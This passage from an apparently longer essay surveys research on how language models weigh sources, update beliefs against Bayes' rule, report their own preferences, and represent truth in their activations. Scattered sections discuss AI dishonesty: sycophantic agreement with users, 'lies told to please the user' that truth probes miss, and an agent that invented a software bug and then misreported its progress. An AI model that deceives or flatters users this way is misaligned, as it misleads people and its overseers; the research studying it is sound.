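Khan, Amani and colleagues (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026) showed twelve models two versions of the same news story under the names of different outlets, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. The versions had the same content, so a consistent choice must come from the name. The larger models had stronger preferences, and their rankings of the outlets were similar.

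Some of the models' preferences between sources depended sensibly on the subject. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the papers were about health, but 19% when they were about computer vision. Other preferences depended on how the source's name was written. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given the full name, and in 53% when given the account's handle on X.

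Khan and colleagues also used real coverage of 3,855 events, with one article from the left, one from the centre and one from the right for each event. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the models' choices shifted noticeably towards the articles that now carried the names they favoured. But the models were choosing the better article, not deciding which of two claims was true.

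Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested disagreements about facts. They gave 13 models pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and events. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The sources were invented too, and included government agencies, newspapers, named individuals and social media users. The researchers measured how much the sources changed the probability of an answer:

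preference = Pr(answer, with sources) − Pr(answer, without sources)

For example, two tables might give different dates of birth for the same person. If a model gives one date a probability of 55% when neither table has a source, and 70% when a registry office supports that date and a social media user supports the other, its preference for the registry office over the social media user is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the 55% removes any leaning the model already had towards that date.

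Overall, the models favoured governments over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. They also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers.

Schuster and colleagues then tested two social media users who agreed with each other against one government agency. When each user had a separate table, every model switched to the users' answer, and the average preference moved by 33.9 points. A second witness can be a good reason to switch, but the models were mostly responding to the repeated text and hardly at all to the second witness. When the researchers put both users' names above a single table, the preference moved by only 6.2 points and the models stayed with the government's answer. When they printed one user's table twice, the preference moved by 30 points.

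Telling the models that repetition shouldn't influence them weakened the effect but usually didn't restore their original ranking of the sources. Further training, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect by up to 79% in one small model. The models had to answer immediately, and one that could reason first might detect that the same table appeared twice.

### When a document contradicts what the model has learned

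Schuster and colleagues invented their facts so that the models would not have learned anything about them in training. Models have usually learned something about real subjects, and a document may contradict it. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) describes the usual way to study such conflicts. The investigator first asks a question without a document to get the model's trained answer, then adds a document that contradicts it and records whether the model keeps its answer, adopts the document's, or gives some other response.

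*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tries to reconcile the different results of such experiments. When Longpre and colleagues replaced one name with another in a passage, models kept their memorised answer 47% of the time. When Xie and colleagues used fluently written passages, models followed the passage 96% of the time. With 50 to 100 passages, models gave the memorised answer in fewer than 3.6% of cases. *Three Regimes* attributes the difference between the first two results to the quality of the evidence. A passage with only the name changed may still contain details that fit the old answer. The experiments were also three years apart and used different models, so they don't give a single figure for how often models follow a passage over their memorised answer.

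*Task Matters* (2025) reports that models are more likely to keep their trained answer when a passage that contradicts it is implausible. In one experiment that *Three Regimes* cites, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% on tasks that called for its own knowledge, but 33.7% when a highly plausible passage contradicted that knowledge.

How often a model changes its answer is a poor measure of how much weight it gives a document. Suppose a model is 99% sure of an answer, and a document lowers that to 60%, so the model keeps its answer. On a different question, another document lowers the model's confidence from 60% to 10%, and it changes its answer. The first document shifted the log odds by 4.2 and the second by only 2.6, but an investigator who counted changed answers would conclude that the second had more influence.

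### Checking revisions against Bayes' rule

To check whether evidence changes a model's confidence in a claim as much as it *should*, an investigator can use the model's own probabilities. Bayes' rule gives the standard by combining the prior, which is how likely the claim seemed before the evidence, with two likelihoods, which are how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false.

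Say a model gives a patient a 20% chance of kidney disease. It also says that a certain urine test comes back positive for 80% of people with the disease and 20% of people without it. After a positive result, its probability should be

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5

The investigator should ask for these numbers in separate context windows, because if the model sees the evidence when it gives its prior, the evidence counts twice. *LEAP* (2026) gives this reason in describing a forecasting method that combines a model's estimates in the same way.

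Suppose the model answers 35% after the positive result. Its log odds should have risen by 1.39, from ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 to 0, but they rose by only 0.77, to ln(0.35/0.65) = −0.62. This is about 55% of the required increase.

A language model may report a 35% probability that a patient is ill when its stated prior implies a higher figure. It may be underreacting to the evidence, or it may have started from a lower prior than it stated. If it considers the evidence four times as likely when the patient is ill as when the patient is well, a prior of about 12% would lead to 35% by Bayes' rule. To distinguish these explanations, the investigator can show the model stronger evidence, such as a result it considers 16 times as likely when the patient is ill.

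| | After evidence 4 times as likely if he is ill | After evidence 16 times as likely if he is ill |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule with the stated prior of 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Bayes' rule with a real prior of 12% | 35% | 68% |
| Stated prior, but it moves 55% of the distance | 35% | 54% |

A model might also give the answers in the last row because it overstates the strength of all evidence when asked about it directly, but uses the correct strength when it revises its opinion.

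In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) compared many changes in language models' beliefs with the changes Bayes' rule requires. In one comparison, the claims were that a speaker's favourite author is Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence was that the speaker prefers reading social observers. They took the probabilities from the model's predictions of the next words, using separate instances for the prior, the likelihoods and the final belief. In all the models they tested, log odds tended to change less than Bayes' rule required. The slope of actual against required changes ranged from 0.295 to 0.482 in the models they list. Perfect updating would give a slope of 1.

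The correlation between actual and required changes was better, between 0.48 and 0.74, and generally increased with model size. This is consistent with the low slopes, because a model that always moved exactly half the required distance would have a perfect correlation. Random error in the measured likelihoods would also flatten the slope, even for a model that updated correctly. These models had at most 14 billion parameters and no post-training, so the numbers may not apply to the assistants people use.

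*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for a model to take evidence into account. It measured the "information processing gap", how far the model's revised beliefs are from the ones Bayes' rule gives. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) describes the comparison as using priors and likelihoods that the model itself supplied for four fixed hypotheses. Some methods produced nearly Bayesian revisions, while others seemed to rely on a rule of thumb that the model had learned.

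The rule of thumb often did better on the tasks. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong. In the example, a positive result may be only about twice as likely in people with the disease as in people without it. Then 35% is close to the truth, and the 50% that follows from the model's stated likelihoods is too high. An investigator who marked the model down for breaking Bayes' rule would miss that its final answer reflects a better estimate of how informative the test is than its stated likelihoods do.

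The prior was more clearly at fault in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, in which Gupta, Corona and colleagues showed models the results of tossing biased coins. The models broadly followed Bayes' rule, and most of their errors came from poor starting assumptions about the coin. By contrast, Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, found that Llama-3.1-70B made too little use of its opponent's play in poker. Its 1,084 estimates of the opponent's hand were slightly closer to those calculated from the cards alone than to those calculated from the cards and the opponent's actions.

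Another check is whether the model's probabilities after each possible result, weighted by the chance of that result, average to its prior. In the example, the test has a 32% chance of being positive, which would raise the probability of disease to 50%, and a 68% chance of being negative, which would lower it to about 6%. The average is 0.32 × 50% + 0.68 × 6% ≈ 20%, the same as the prior. If a positive result raised the probability only to 35%, the average would be about 15%, so the model could expect its estimate of the probability to fall just by ordering the test. Mathematicians call the requirement that the average equal the prior the martingale property. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes an earlier study in which modern language models violated it.

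Filbry and colleagues found that models generally broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning, but that modern reasoning models could calculate the right answer exactly. When they could also run code, they came close even on problems with no exact formula. The problems, set in an invented world of proteins, included the prior. The results show that a model can apply Bayes' rule when asked to, but it may not revise its own opinions that way.

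### What models say they find convincing

An investigator can also ask a model directly what it counts as good evidence. Wan and colleagues had models rate paragraphs from 1 to 5 for how convincing they were, and the ratings had little to do with which paragraphs won when set against an opposing paragraph. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the models rated each paragraph alone. Khan and colleagues compared how models said they ranked sources with the rankings their choices revealed, and found that the two agreed well for some models and badly for others. When asked directly, GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to favour news accounts on X with fewer followers, but in its choices it gave more weight to accounts with many.

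Schuster and colleagues compared stated preferences with behaviour on 15 contrasts between sources in each of 13 models, making 195 comparisons. In 139, the model's stated preference matched the direction of its behaviour but was stronger. In 38, the two went in opposite directions. The models also agreed with each other more in their stated preferences than in their behaviour (0.77 against 0.59, where 1 means identical rankings). Like Harries's GPs, the models may be repeating a common view of what *ought* to count.

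A model may also hold people to a standard it doesn't follow. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o a scenario in which a man or a woman performs surgery, and asked how likely each was to be a doctor. The models used the base rates for men and women in their own judgments but condemned a person who did the same.

### Obedience, agreement and prior knowledge

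Any of these measurements can pick up something other than a standard of evidence. For example, a model may ignore references because the prompt told it to use only the information in the text. The investigator can check for this by varying the instruction and seeing which weights persist. Khan and colleagues did this with a shopping task and with news articles. When they told GPT-4.1-Nano to prioritise price, it chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48.4%. But telling models not to be biased towards any news source hardly changed their choices of article. The preference for certain outlets seems to come from more than following instructions, whereas much of the weight on price in the shopping task came from the prompt.

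It is harder to tell whether a model is responding to evidence or just agreeing with the user, because a user's opinion can *be* evidence. If a nurse tells the model that she thinks a patient has kidney disease, her opinion is some evidence that the patient has it. *BASIL* (2025) compares the model's revised probability with the one that Bayes' rule gives. Suppose the model starts at a 20% probability of disease, and estimates that a nurse would say this about 60% of patients who have the disease and 30% of those who don't. Her remark should then raise the probability to 33%. If the model goes to 70%, some of the increase probably comes from a tendency to agree with the user. The investigator can also attribute the same opinion to a nurse who isn't part of the conversation and see whether the model gives it less weight.

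The model may also already know the answer, in which case the documents could seem to persuade it when they had no effect. Investigators can avoid this problem by using invented facts. With real questions, they can first ask the model without any documents, then measure how its answer changes when the documents are added. They should word the question in several ways, because a model's trained knowledge can be inconsistent and produce different answers to different wordings, as *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) notes.

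### When a weight counts as a commitment

Even after these checks, a measured weight may describe only the experiment that produced it. In *do llms have beliefs*, Wilder applies the interpretationist's test of prediction to language models' beliefs, and the test also works for standards of evidence. If the weight a model gives to government sources in questions about buildings also predicts its answers to newly worded questions about people, in fresh context windows, there is good reason to call it a commitment. If the weight appears only after the model is prompted to trust official sources, it belongs to that instance rather than to the model.

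The investigator also has to describe the commitment correctly. Someone who saw only the experiment with two social media users in separate tables might report that models treat agreement between witnesses as evidence. That would predict a similar shift when both names appear above one table, which didn't happen. Both results fit the description that models treat repeated text as more credible. This standard may be foolish, but a foolish standard can still be a commitment, as the passenger's rule about row 13 is.

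Some weights fail this test even though they are easy to measure. Khan and colleagues gave models a news outlet's age, either in years or as a founding year. The models often drew different conclusions about the outlet's prestige from the two descriptions, though both contain the same information. An investigator who used only one description could have calculated a precise weight for age, but it would have been little help in predicting how the model would treat the same outlet under the other description.

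## Testing whether a language model can report its own commitments

A language model that relies more on government agencies than on social media users will usually report this when asked. But most people would guess that the model does this, and its report may also be a guess. A correct report of its own standards therefore doesn't show that the model has any access to the process behind its answers.

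Suppose a model that picks patients for a kidney test says it gives blood pressure a lot of weight. Its training text probably contained thousands of statements that blood pressure matters, so it could give this answer from general knowledge alone. If its last ten decisions are still in its context window, it could work out what they have in common, as an observer would. Or it may have stored a fact about itself, as people can know they snore because someone told them.

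Stich's test of conscious access is hard to apply to a model, but researchers can check whether a model's report depends on the state it describes. For example, if they change how much weight the model gives to blood pressure, its report of that weight should change too.

### Teaching a model preferences it could not guess

Much as John and Edwards did with their diamond-pricing students, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, taught sets of weights to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models that are now several generations old, and then asked for them back. They used 100 characters, each facing one kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, was shopping for a condo. The options always differed in five attributes, and each attribute had a random weight *w* between −100 and 100. The character chose the option with the higher score:

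score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *w*₄*x*₄ + *w*₅*x*₅

Here *x* is the option's value on an attribute, rescaled so that attributes are comparable. Suppose Macbeth's weights are 60 for floor area, −80 for ceiling height and 0 for everything else. A condo with values of 0.9 for floor area and 0.8 for ceiling height scores 54 − 64 = −10, and one with values of 0.4 and 0.2 scores 24 − 16 = 8. Macbeth takes the smaller condo with the lower ceilings, a choice nobody could have predicted from what people usually like.

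The researchers fine-tuned the models, training them further on 50 choices by each character. These examples never stated the weights behind the choices. The models then made 50 new choices for each character, from which the researchers estimated the weights the models were now using. These estimates correlated with the original weights at 0.84 and 0.87, so the models had learned the preferences fairly well.

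Finally, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. They asked ten times per character, each time in a fresh context window, and averaged the answers. They also asked the original models, which had not seen the characters' choices, the same questions. If a model could guess the answers from common sense, the original models should have done well too.

| Correlation between reported weights and weights used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
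|---|---|---|
| Original model's reports, compared with the fine-tuned model's choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Fine-tuned model's reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Fine-tuned model's reports after training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reports on new characters, before training in self-report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Reports on new characters, after training in self-report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

To train the models to report their weights, the researchers showed them the weights used to generate the examples for half the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The models' own weights were slightly different, probably because of common sense, such as a lingering preference for large condos. The researchers didn't train on those weights because they didn't want to teach the models to report only common sense. Trained models did almost as well as people, for whom the highest correlation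 that Plunkett and colleagues know of is about 0.80.

The last two rows concern 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, for whom the models had learned no special preferences. Common sense could explain both the choices and the reports, so the correlations of 0.46 and 0.40 are hard to interpret. The rise to about 0.7 is more interesting, because the training included nothing about these characters.

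Training might improve a model's reports just by teaching it the sign convention. A model that prefers cheap cereal might report a weight of 80 for price, meaning that price matters a lot, when its choices imply −80. Training on correct answers would teach it to use the minus sign. An investigator could explain the convention in the question and see how much the training still helps.

As with the diamond students, though, the reports may not describe how the model itself chooses. A model that chooses on Macbeth's behalf may have learned a fact about Macbeth, just as a shop assistant who has served him for years could describe his taste without examining her own mind. Plunkett and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may, as a side effect, have given the models a disposition to report the weights without any "looking inward", and they don't claim that the models introspected.

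### What introspection would require

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection. *Privileged access* means that the report depends on the model's internal states in a way that nobody could reconstruct from the input alone. *Second-order computation* means that the model represents another of its own representations, as in "I produced that answer by guessing".

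Some earlier experiments failed to establish even privileged access. Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" into two groups according to a model's activations. They showed the model some of the results and asked it to sort the rest, which it did fairly well. But the groups largely matched whether the sentence described someone doing something wrong, which the model could tell from the sentence alone. When Singh and colleagues changed the measurement so that it no longer followed the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than if it had always given the more common answer.

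They found a similar problem in a study of conflicts between documents and trained knowledge. Its designers had asked models to predict how strongly their own activations favoured a trained answer, such as Paris, over a false one in a document, such as Rome. A simple classifier that received only the names "France" and "Rome" did at least as well as the models. So a model might correctly predict which answer will prevail because some names are easier to override than others, without using any information about its own state.

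Plunkett's experiment provides much better evidence of privileged access. The original models couldn't answer the same questions that the fine-tuned models received, so the answers weren't in the input.

Second-order computation is harder to show. A model uses its activations to label a film review as negative, but nobody would say that it is reporting on them. Singh and colleagues also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations are unusually large. This rule could be very reliable without monitoring anything in the relevant sense.

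In experiments published in 2025, Jack Lindsey added a pattern representing a concept to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models, which could sometimes tell that something had happened. Singh and colleagues question what this result shows. They tried a version of the experiment on four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In some trials they left the activations alone and used the prompt to push the model towards the concept. In these trials too, the models often claimed that someone had tampered with their activations, even when instructed to distinguish the two cases. The models seem to have detected that something was unusual, but not what it was.

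Plunkett's design doesn't test for second-order computation, because a model might store the information that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings and use it both to choose and to report, without representing itself as choosing. This limitation matters a great deal to someone asking whether models are self-aware. An investigator of tacit commitments needs only a report that is true and that would have been different if the commitment had been different.

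### Whether reports and decisions have a common cause

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) distinguishes two requirements for a self-report. A self-report is *faithful* if it matches what the model does, and *grounded* if it arises from the process it describes. A doctor might order tests out of habit but recite a guideline whenever someone asks about her method. If her habit happens to match the guideline, her account is faithful but not grounded. Atkinson and colleagues raise the possibility of a model like this, which they call a "correct confabulator".

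Researchers repeated Plunkett's experiment with open-weight Qwen3 models and saved copies of the largest one during training. In an early copy, the preference weights inferred from its choices correlated at 0.82 with the weights it was supposed to learn, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. In a later copy, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained it to report anything. The early copy acted consistently on preferences it mostly could not describe, which makes it a good artificial example of tacit commitments.

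The model could not describe its preferences when it had to answer immediately. When the researchers let it reason first, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout the training, though they tried this in only one run. Perhaps the model imagined a few choices and worked out its preferences from those. The family doctors who discovered what had bothered them about a patient by talking to a colleague may have done something similar.

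The difference between the copies seems to depend partly on where the model stores what it has learned. When the researchers removed the new training layer by layer, the later copy's choices and reports changed five or six layers earlier than the early copy's. They also trained a smaller model, which learned to make the choices but not to describe them. When they restricted its training to the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, its reports were much more accurate. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that a model can put a preference into words only if it stores the preference in early enough layers for its existing language mechanisms to use.

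To look for grounding, the researchers added one new character to each of 64 models, in 32 pairs. Both models in a pair made good choices for that character, but only one gave accurate reports. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each part of the new training contributed to its choices and to its reports. They then measured the similarity of the two patterns on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average similarity was 0.34 for the models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others.

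In a more direct test, they then switched on only the parts of the model that mattered most for one task and tested it on the other. The models with accurate reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the full effect. This is good evidence that these models' choices and reports depended on some of the same internal parts.

However, all the accurate models were built on the later copy and all the inaccurate ones on the early copy, so some of the difference could come from how long the copies had trained. The two groups' scores also overlap, so an individual model's score is only weak evidence about that model. A low score might come from a correct confabulator, or from a model whose common cause the measurement missed.

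### Changes that models fail to report

One can also alter a model's activations directly, rather than teach it new preferences, and test whether it can report the change. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, did this with eight open-weight models of up to 15 billion parameters. In some runs he changed the activations at one layer while the model worked on an ordinary test question. In "sham" runs he changed nothing, to identify models that would report a change either way. Mistral 7B reported a change in 95% of the altered runs, but also in 90% of the sham runs. Every usable answer from Qwen2.5 7B was that nothing had changed.

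Ferrara measured how often a model's report correctly identified the altered run in a pair of runs, one altered and one sham. Guessing would score 0.5, and the reports scored 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs, all from Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The comparison of all eight models had only 508 pairs, some models often gave answers the software couldn't read, and the individual scores fell on both sides of 0.5. The result is therefore much more precise for those two models than for the other six.

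The activations of these two models did contain the information. For each model, Ferrara trained a probe, a simple classifier that learns to read some property from a model's activations. At the altered layer, the probes distinguished altered from sham runs with accuracies of 95.8% for Qwen and 75.0% for Mistral. At the deeper layers he tested, they made no mistakes on the 48 examples he had set aside, so the change was still detectable shortly before the model gave its answer.

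To check that the experiment could recognise a correct report, Ferrara fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5 7B to report such changes, using 400 random alterations. The copy then reported a change for all 100 new alterations and for none of 100 sham runs. A model of this size can therefore learn to put the information into words. The original model may still have lacked this ability, since the training may have created the connection between the activations and the answer.

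The original Qwen model always said that nothing had changed, but when Ferrara asked how confident it was, its confidence averaged 62% in the altered runs and 86% in the sham runs. Given one run of each kind, picking the one with lower confidence would identify the altered run about 65% of the time. This was the strongest such result among the eight models, so luck may have exaggerated it. It still resembles Reilly and Doherty's finding that people recognised their own policies more easily than they could state them. A model might likewise partly succeed at one kind of question about itself while failing another.

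Ferrara concludes that the failure lies between the internal state and the verbal report. This seems right for the two models with probes, although a probe can also pick up information that the model never uses. But nothing in ordinary training would teach a model to describe alterations like his, such as a change at layer 16. Similarly, a doctor could tell you that a patient's swollen ankles worried her, but not that someone had stimulated a few of her own brain cells. The experiment is a good reason not to assume that nothing has happened inside a model because it reports nothing, but it is weaker evidence about whether a model can report what it treats as a sign of disease.

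### What a model is ready to say

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) starts from the fact that people can describe an image that comes into their head but don't notice their brain controlling their breathing and posture. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a similar division in Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

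They wanted to know which words a given set of activations tends to make the model say, either immediately or later on. For each layer *ℓ*, they calculated

*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*_ℓ

where *h*_ℓ is the list of activations at that layer and *h*_final is the list at the last layer, for the same token or any later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first list affects the second. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over a thousand texts to find what the activations dispose the model to say in general, rather than in one particular sentence. Multiplying *h*_ℓ by *J*_ℓ, and converting the result into a score for each token in the model's vocabulary, gives a ranked list of words. They call this tool the Jacobian lens.

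When researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the model said it. They replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, and the model said it had been thinking of rugby.

The researchers then split the model's representation of a concept into the part the lens could detect and the rest. The detectable part made up only about 6 or 7% of the representation's variance but had far more influence on the model's answers. Swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equally large change to the rest.

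The same part of a representation also affects the model's reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the lens pattern for Spanish with the one for French. The model then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and "Victor Hugo" instead of "Gabriel García Márquez" when asked for a famous author in that language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. Stich's two marks of a belief, access and integration, seem to occur together here, while whatever keeps the model writing in Spanish looks more like a subdoxastic state. In a wider test with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swaps produced the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps.

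Another experiment shows that the lens does not mark a fixed boundary between what a model can say and what it only acts on. The model read passages whose lines were all about the same length. When it continued a passage, it broke its own lines at about the right place, so it must have been tracking the number of characters. Yet no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not change where it broke lines.

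When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered "46". The swap now changed its answer to "65". When they asked for the first letter of the number, the swap similarly changed the answer from "F" to "S". The line length had been guiding the model's behaviour without appearing in the lens, but it wasn't a tacit commitment, because the model could report it as soon as someone asked. An investigator who looked at the lens only while the model was writing would have wrongly concluded that the commitment was tacit.

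The lens can also miss things that a model can say. It names only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" shows up as two words. A standard of evidence may be even harder to detect, because the weight a model gives to a urine test could be stored in the strengths of its connections and never become active as a concept. Gurnee and colleagues also can't predict which tasks will use the representations they found, so one can't yet use the lens to list a model's tacit commitments.

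### Judging a model's account of itself

Suppose a model's choices show that it gives a patient's age a lot of weight, but it reports that age hardly matters. As with the doctor, the investigator should vary the question before calling the commitment tacit, such as by letting the model reason first or asking how confident it is. Even if every version fails to elicit an accurate report, a probe might find the information in the model's activations, and training might teach the model to report it.

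If the model correctly reports that age matters a great deal, the commitment isn't tacit, however the model produced its answer. But the investigator can't assume that its next report will be correct. A model that relies on common sense will be wrong in the cases where its standards are unusual, and those are often the ones he most wants to know about. He could fine-tune a copy to treat youth as a sign of kidney disease and check whether its report changes. He should ask at several points during training, because the report may change later than the decisions, as it did in the Qwen model.

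If he trains the model to describe its weights more accurately, he also has to check that the training hasn't changed how it decides. Gurnee and colleagues found that related training can have this effect. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to give principled reflections when someone interrupted its work to ask for them, and computed the training signal only from those reflections. They tested it, without asking it to reflect, on cases in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to summarise its progress. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and rose to 0.22 when the researchers removed the lens patterns for words such as "honestly" and "truth". Training a model to say that it weighs age lightly might likewise lead it to weigh age lightly, so he should estimate the weights from its choices again after the training.

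## Looking for beliefs inside a language model

Smolin and Wilder could predict a strong model's answers about a kidney patient fairly well from a single number, but two explanations fit this result. The model may use one estimate for every answer, or it may report risks and recommend tests using separate routines that happen to agree. Asking more questions may never show which explanation is right. But if there is a single estimate, the model has to compute it somewhere, and changing it there should change both the reported risk and the recommendation.

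Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give another reason to look inside a language model. Bets and scoring rules work poorly on a model, which can't be paid and may have no preferences, but researchers can see and alter all its activations. The later success of Smolin and Wilder's method suggests that behaviour is a better guide to belief than Herrmann and Levinstein expected, at least for strong models.

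### How a probe works

A truth probe is a probe that estimates whether the statement a model has just read is true. To train one, a researcher collects statements whose truth nobody disputes, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan". She runs each through the model and records the activations at one layer for the last token. There are thousands of these in a real model, but two are enough to show the method. Call them *h*₁ and *h*₂. The probe calculates

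score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + *b*

Pr(true) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−score))

The training adjusts *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* until true statements get high probabilities and false ones get low probabilities. If the resulting values are 2, −1 and −2, then activations of 3 and 1 for "Paris is in France" give a score of 3 and a probability of 95%. Activations of 1 and 2 for "Paris is in Japan" give a score of −2 and a probability of 12%. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, which researchers often call a truth direction. The researcher then tests the probe on statements left out of the training, preferably about other subjects.

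The probe never sees the text, so if it does well, the activations must contain information about which statements are true. But the model may not use that information. If a clinic kept diabetic patients' files in yellow folders, anyone with a photograph of the doctor's desk could tell which patients had diabetes, even if the doctor never noticed the colour of the folders.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) tested whether replacing a model's internal representation of a belief would change its recommendation to fit. It did, while a random change to the activations had hardly any effect. In the upper layers, the belief was still readable, but changing it no longer changed the recommendation, perhaps because the model had already used it by then.

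### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a representation is more like a belief the better it meets four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They developed these standards partly in response to the failures of early truth probes.

*Accuracy* means that the probe is usually right about things on which the model should have true beliefs. True beliefs would help explain why the model performs so well. Someone interpreting an unknown language would start in the same way, by assuming that a speaker is right about whether it's raining, and would look for her mistakes only later.

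In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes for accuracy alone, and the probes did very well on the pair's statements, none of which contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Accuracy fell even when the probes had trained on some other negated sentences.

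More varied sentences would fix that fault, but accuracy alone still wouldn't show that a probe had learned to detect truth. In any collection of statements whose truth or falsity is undisputed, the true ones are also the ones that most Westerners believe and that anyone can check online, so the probe might have learned either of those properties instead. The researcher can't easily separate them from truth by adding disputed claims, because she doesn't know which of those are true.

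*Coherence* means that the probabilities the probe assigns are consistent with each other. If it assigns a high probability to "the cup is to the right of the dog", it should also assign a high probability to "the dog is to the left of the cup" and a low one to the negation of either. Its probabilities should also be consistent for sentences joined by "and" or "or". A researcher can test coherence without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent probe shouldn't assign a high probability both to its being even and to its being odd.

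In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues used a version of this idea to find a truth direction without labelling any statement true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein found that this method also failed when they rephrased sentences using negations. The underlying difficulty is that claims that are true in a novel, or true according to most Westerners, can be about as coherent as claims that are actually true.

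*Uniformity* means that one method of reading a model's beliefs works across subjects. Without it, we couldn't use a probe trained on cities to find out what a model thinks about kidneys. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that the truth direction could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as a practical requirement, since a model might track truth in different ways for different subjects and just be hard for us to read. Uniformity isn't sufficient for belief either, because a direction representing "most people believe this" could also be the same in every subject.

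*Use* means that the model relies on the representation to decide what to output, as one relies on a belief. Suppose someone going out in the rain asks the model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If a researcher makes the model represent "umbrellas keep people dry" as false, the model should stop recommending the umbrella. Marks and Tegmark tried a simpler version, changing the representation of a statement and checking whether the model still called it true.

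However, a state can affect answers without being a belief. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a "behavioral factuality" direction. In simple contexts, shifting a model's internal state along this direction makes it more likely to answer yes to *every* question. A researcher who tested only true statements might mistake the direction for the model's representation of truth. For questions about chakras, the same shift had opposite effects in an empty context and after a long conversation.

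Looking at how a model uses its beliefs also brings back the trade-off between belief and desire. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that honest and deceptive models would both do better with true beliefs but would use them differently. So a researcher can't say exactly how an answer should change without assuming something about the model's aims.

### How well probes generalise

The failure with negation depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple positive statements and tested them on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10, the probes ranked false statements above true ones nearly every time, but in the middle layers they generalised well. One explanation is that the early layers represent associations, such as the one between Paris and France, and the model takes the "not" into account later. A probe on an early layer would then detect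 the association, which is only one input to the model's judgment of whether the statement is true.

Results across tasks have been mixed. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a separate probe for each task on three small models and found that probes often did badly on the other tasks. The more two probes' directions differed, the worse each did on the other's task. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), published the same month, reports that probes generalise well. It attributes the remaining failures to models that represent truth inconsistently, and argues that simple probes are good enough when a truth direction exists.

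*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) helps reconcile these results. On Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four, but it missed lies told to please the user. A probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them. So a direction that works broadly can exist even when a narrowly trained probe doesn't find it. The gap between lies told to please the user and the other types was larger in chat models than in the base models they came from, so post-training seems to have widened it.

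A probe trained on facts about cities may fail to flag cases where the kidney model agrees with a nurse's mistaken diagnosis. An investigator would want to include such cases in the probe's training data, then test the probe on another kind of dishonesty excluded from that data.

### Changing the representation

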